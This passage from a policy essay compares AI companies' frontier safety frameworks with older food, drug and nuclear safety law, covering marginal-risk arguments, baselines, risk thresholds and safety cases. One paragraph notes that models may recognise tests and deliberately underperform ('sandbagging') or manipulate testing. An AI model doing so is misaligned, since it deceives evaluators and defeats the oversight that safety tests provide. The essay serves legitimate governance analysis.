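Anthropic wants Congress to act too. A leaked draft of its preferred bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was clearly better than no bill. Calvin complained that the draft also seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models. In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei offers these as a minimum and opposes broad federal pre-emption of state laws.

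### The old devices in a new setting

Most of the methods that regulators and companies have used to soften strict safety laws have counterparts in the AI frameworks.

| Device | In safety law | In AI frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | The FDA treats a carcinogenic impurity separately from the dye that contains it | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm |
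| Measurement limit | The FDA called an amount of drug residue below its limit "no residue" | "Cannot rule out" brought stricter controls on Astra, but not a halt |
| Trivial risk | The EPA tried to exempt cancer risks below 1 in a million | Companies may discount a risk that rivals already create |
| Exemption | The NRC excuses a plant from a particular requirement | Vetted testers get functions that the public does not |
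| Deadline | The NRC let Davis-Besse run past its inspection date | Anthropic finished some tests three days late in 2024 and doubled the interval to six months |
| Cost | ALARP lets an operator refuse a grossly disproportionate precaution | Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks |

The deadline row on its own is unfair to Anthropic. Anthropic says the delay allowed better testing, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own filters almost three months early.

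The row on trivial risk does not show the most important difference. A de minimis exception covers tiny risks. The companies' version, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, covers a risk that may be large but that one company adds little to. Suppose five companies offer models that could each help a terrorist equally well. Withdrawing one model would change nothing, so the marginal risk of each is close to zero, and each company can justify staying on the market even though the five together cause the entire danger.

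OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival slows this process, since it cannot copy the least protective competitor. Anthropic requires its board and an independent trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on the argument, and says it will acknowledge when its models pose a high absolute risk. These checks are useful, but none of them requires anyone to add up the five companies' risks and act on the total.

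The definitions already address a similar problem, small increases in risk that add up over time, by using fixed baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a would-be weapon maker compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Suppose each new model raises an amateur's chance of success by 1 percentage point over the previous one. Every model would pass if compared only with its predecessor, but the tenth would show a 10-point rise over the 2021 baseline. The definitions could similarly exclude rivals' models from the baseline, but a company might then withhold a model when doing so would protect nobody.

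Better instruments made the Delaney Clause stricter, whereas AI tests become less informative as models improve. Once a model scores 100 per cent, as Astra did, the test can no longer show how far beyond the threshold it is, and questions from an old test may have entered the training data. Unlike animals in feeding studies, models may also notice that they are being tested and hide what they can do. OpenAI plans for "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use, and Anthropic's policy mentions systems that can "detect and manipulate testing".

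Three other differences make AI thresholds weaker than the laws they resemble. The developer writes the threshold and can amend it, whereas the FDA could not amend the Delaney Clause. Outsiders have little power to enforce it. A consumer group's petition forced the FDA to act on Red No. 3, but under the Californian law only the attorney general can seek penalties when a developer violates its framework. A mistake may also be permanent, because no regulator can recall a trained model's files after somebody steals them, whereas Congress could let saccharin back on sale or ban it again.

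### Fixed limits or safety arguments

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless they took adequate precautions. Koessler and colleagues asked how to tell whether a capability threshold keeps risk below such a level. In their method, someone first sets a limit on how likely a given harm may be, then traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to that harm. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

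An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose society will accept an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of a biological attack that kills a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. If 1,000 people a year would attempt such an attack with an AI model's help, the model may raise each one's chance of success by no more than

1/10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 10 million.

No experiment with human volunteers could detect such a small change. If the true number of attempts were 10,000, the permitted increase would be ten times smaller. A company would have to measure something else, such as whether a student could follow the model's instructions in a laboratory, and guess how the result relates to the limit.

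The limits in existing safety law would not transfer easily to AI either. British regulators consider a yearly death risk of 1 in a million per person broadly acceptable. In a world of 8 billion people, the same figure would allow a 1 in 125 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people at random. A limit on AI catastrophes would therefore have to cover the chance of the whole event as well as the risk to each person.

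Koessler and colleagues still thought risk thresholds were worth setting, because they would make companies act on their risk estimates and leave less room for motivated reasoning about what is acceptable once a model is ready. They also listed objections, including that the estimates are poor, that a firm threshold rewards whoever produces a low estimate, and that how to weigh AI's benefits against its harms is a hard moral question. They concluded that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that regulators ultimately had the most legitimacy to define them.

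The companies have since changed direction. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Anthropic now prefers strong arguments for safety to lists of controls required in advance, which it found "overly rigid". One of its own thresholds offers some evidence for this view. In 2023 it set a threshold for models that could survive on their own, but it later decided that the abilities it had described did not justify the safeguards that crossing the threshold would have triggered. An absolute rule would have required those safeguards anyway, much as the Delaney Clause required the FDA to ban dyes that it thought harmless.

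Supporters of fixed limits can answer that this shows only that the threshold was in the wrong place. A developer that can always replace a limit with an argument will seldom lose, because it chooses the evidence and decides whether that evidence is good enough. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe this to justify building the technology.

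The case for relying on safety arguments is weaker in AI than in industries where a regulator can reject them. A British reactor operator writes its own safety case, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation can turn it down. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision and usually only report it to the board. The company says it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' arguments are adequate. For now, it promises outside review in certain cases and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, which may be after the decision. The policy gives them no power to stop a release.
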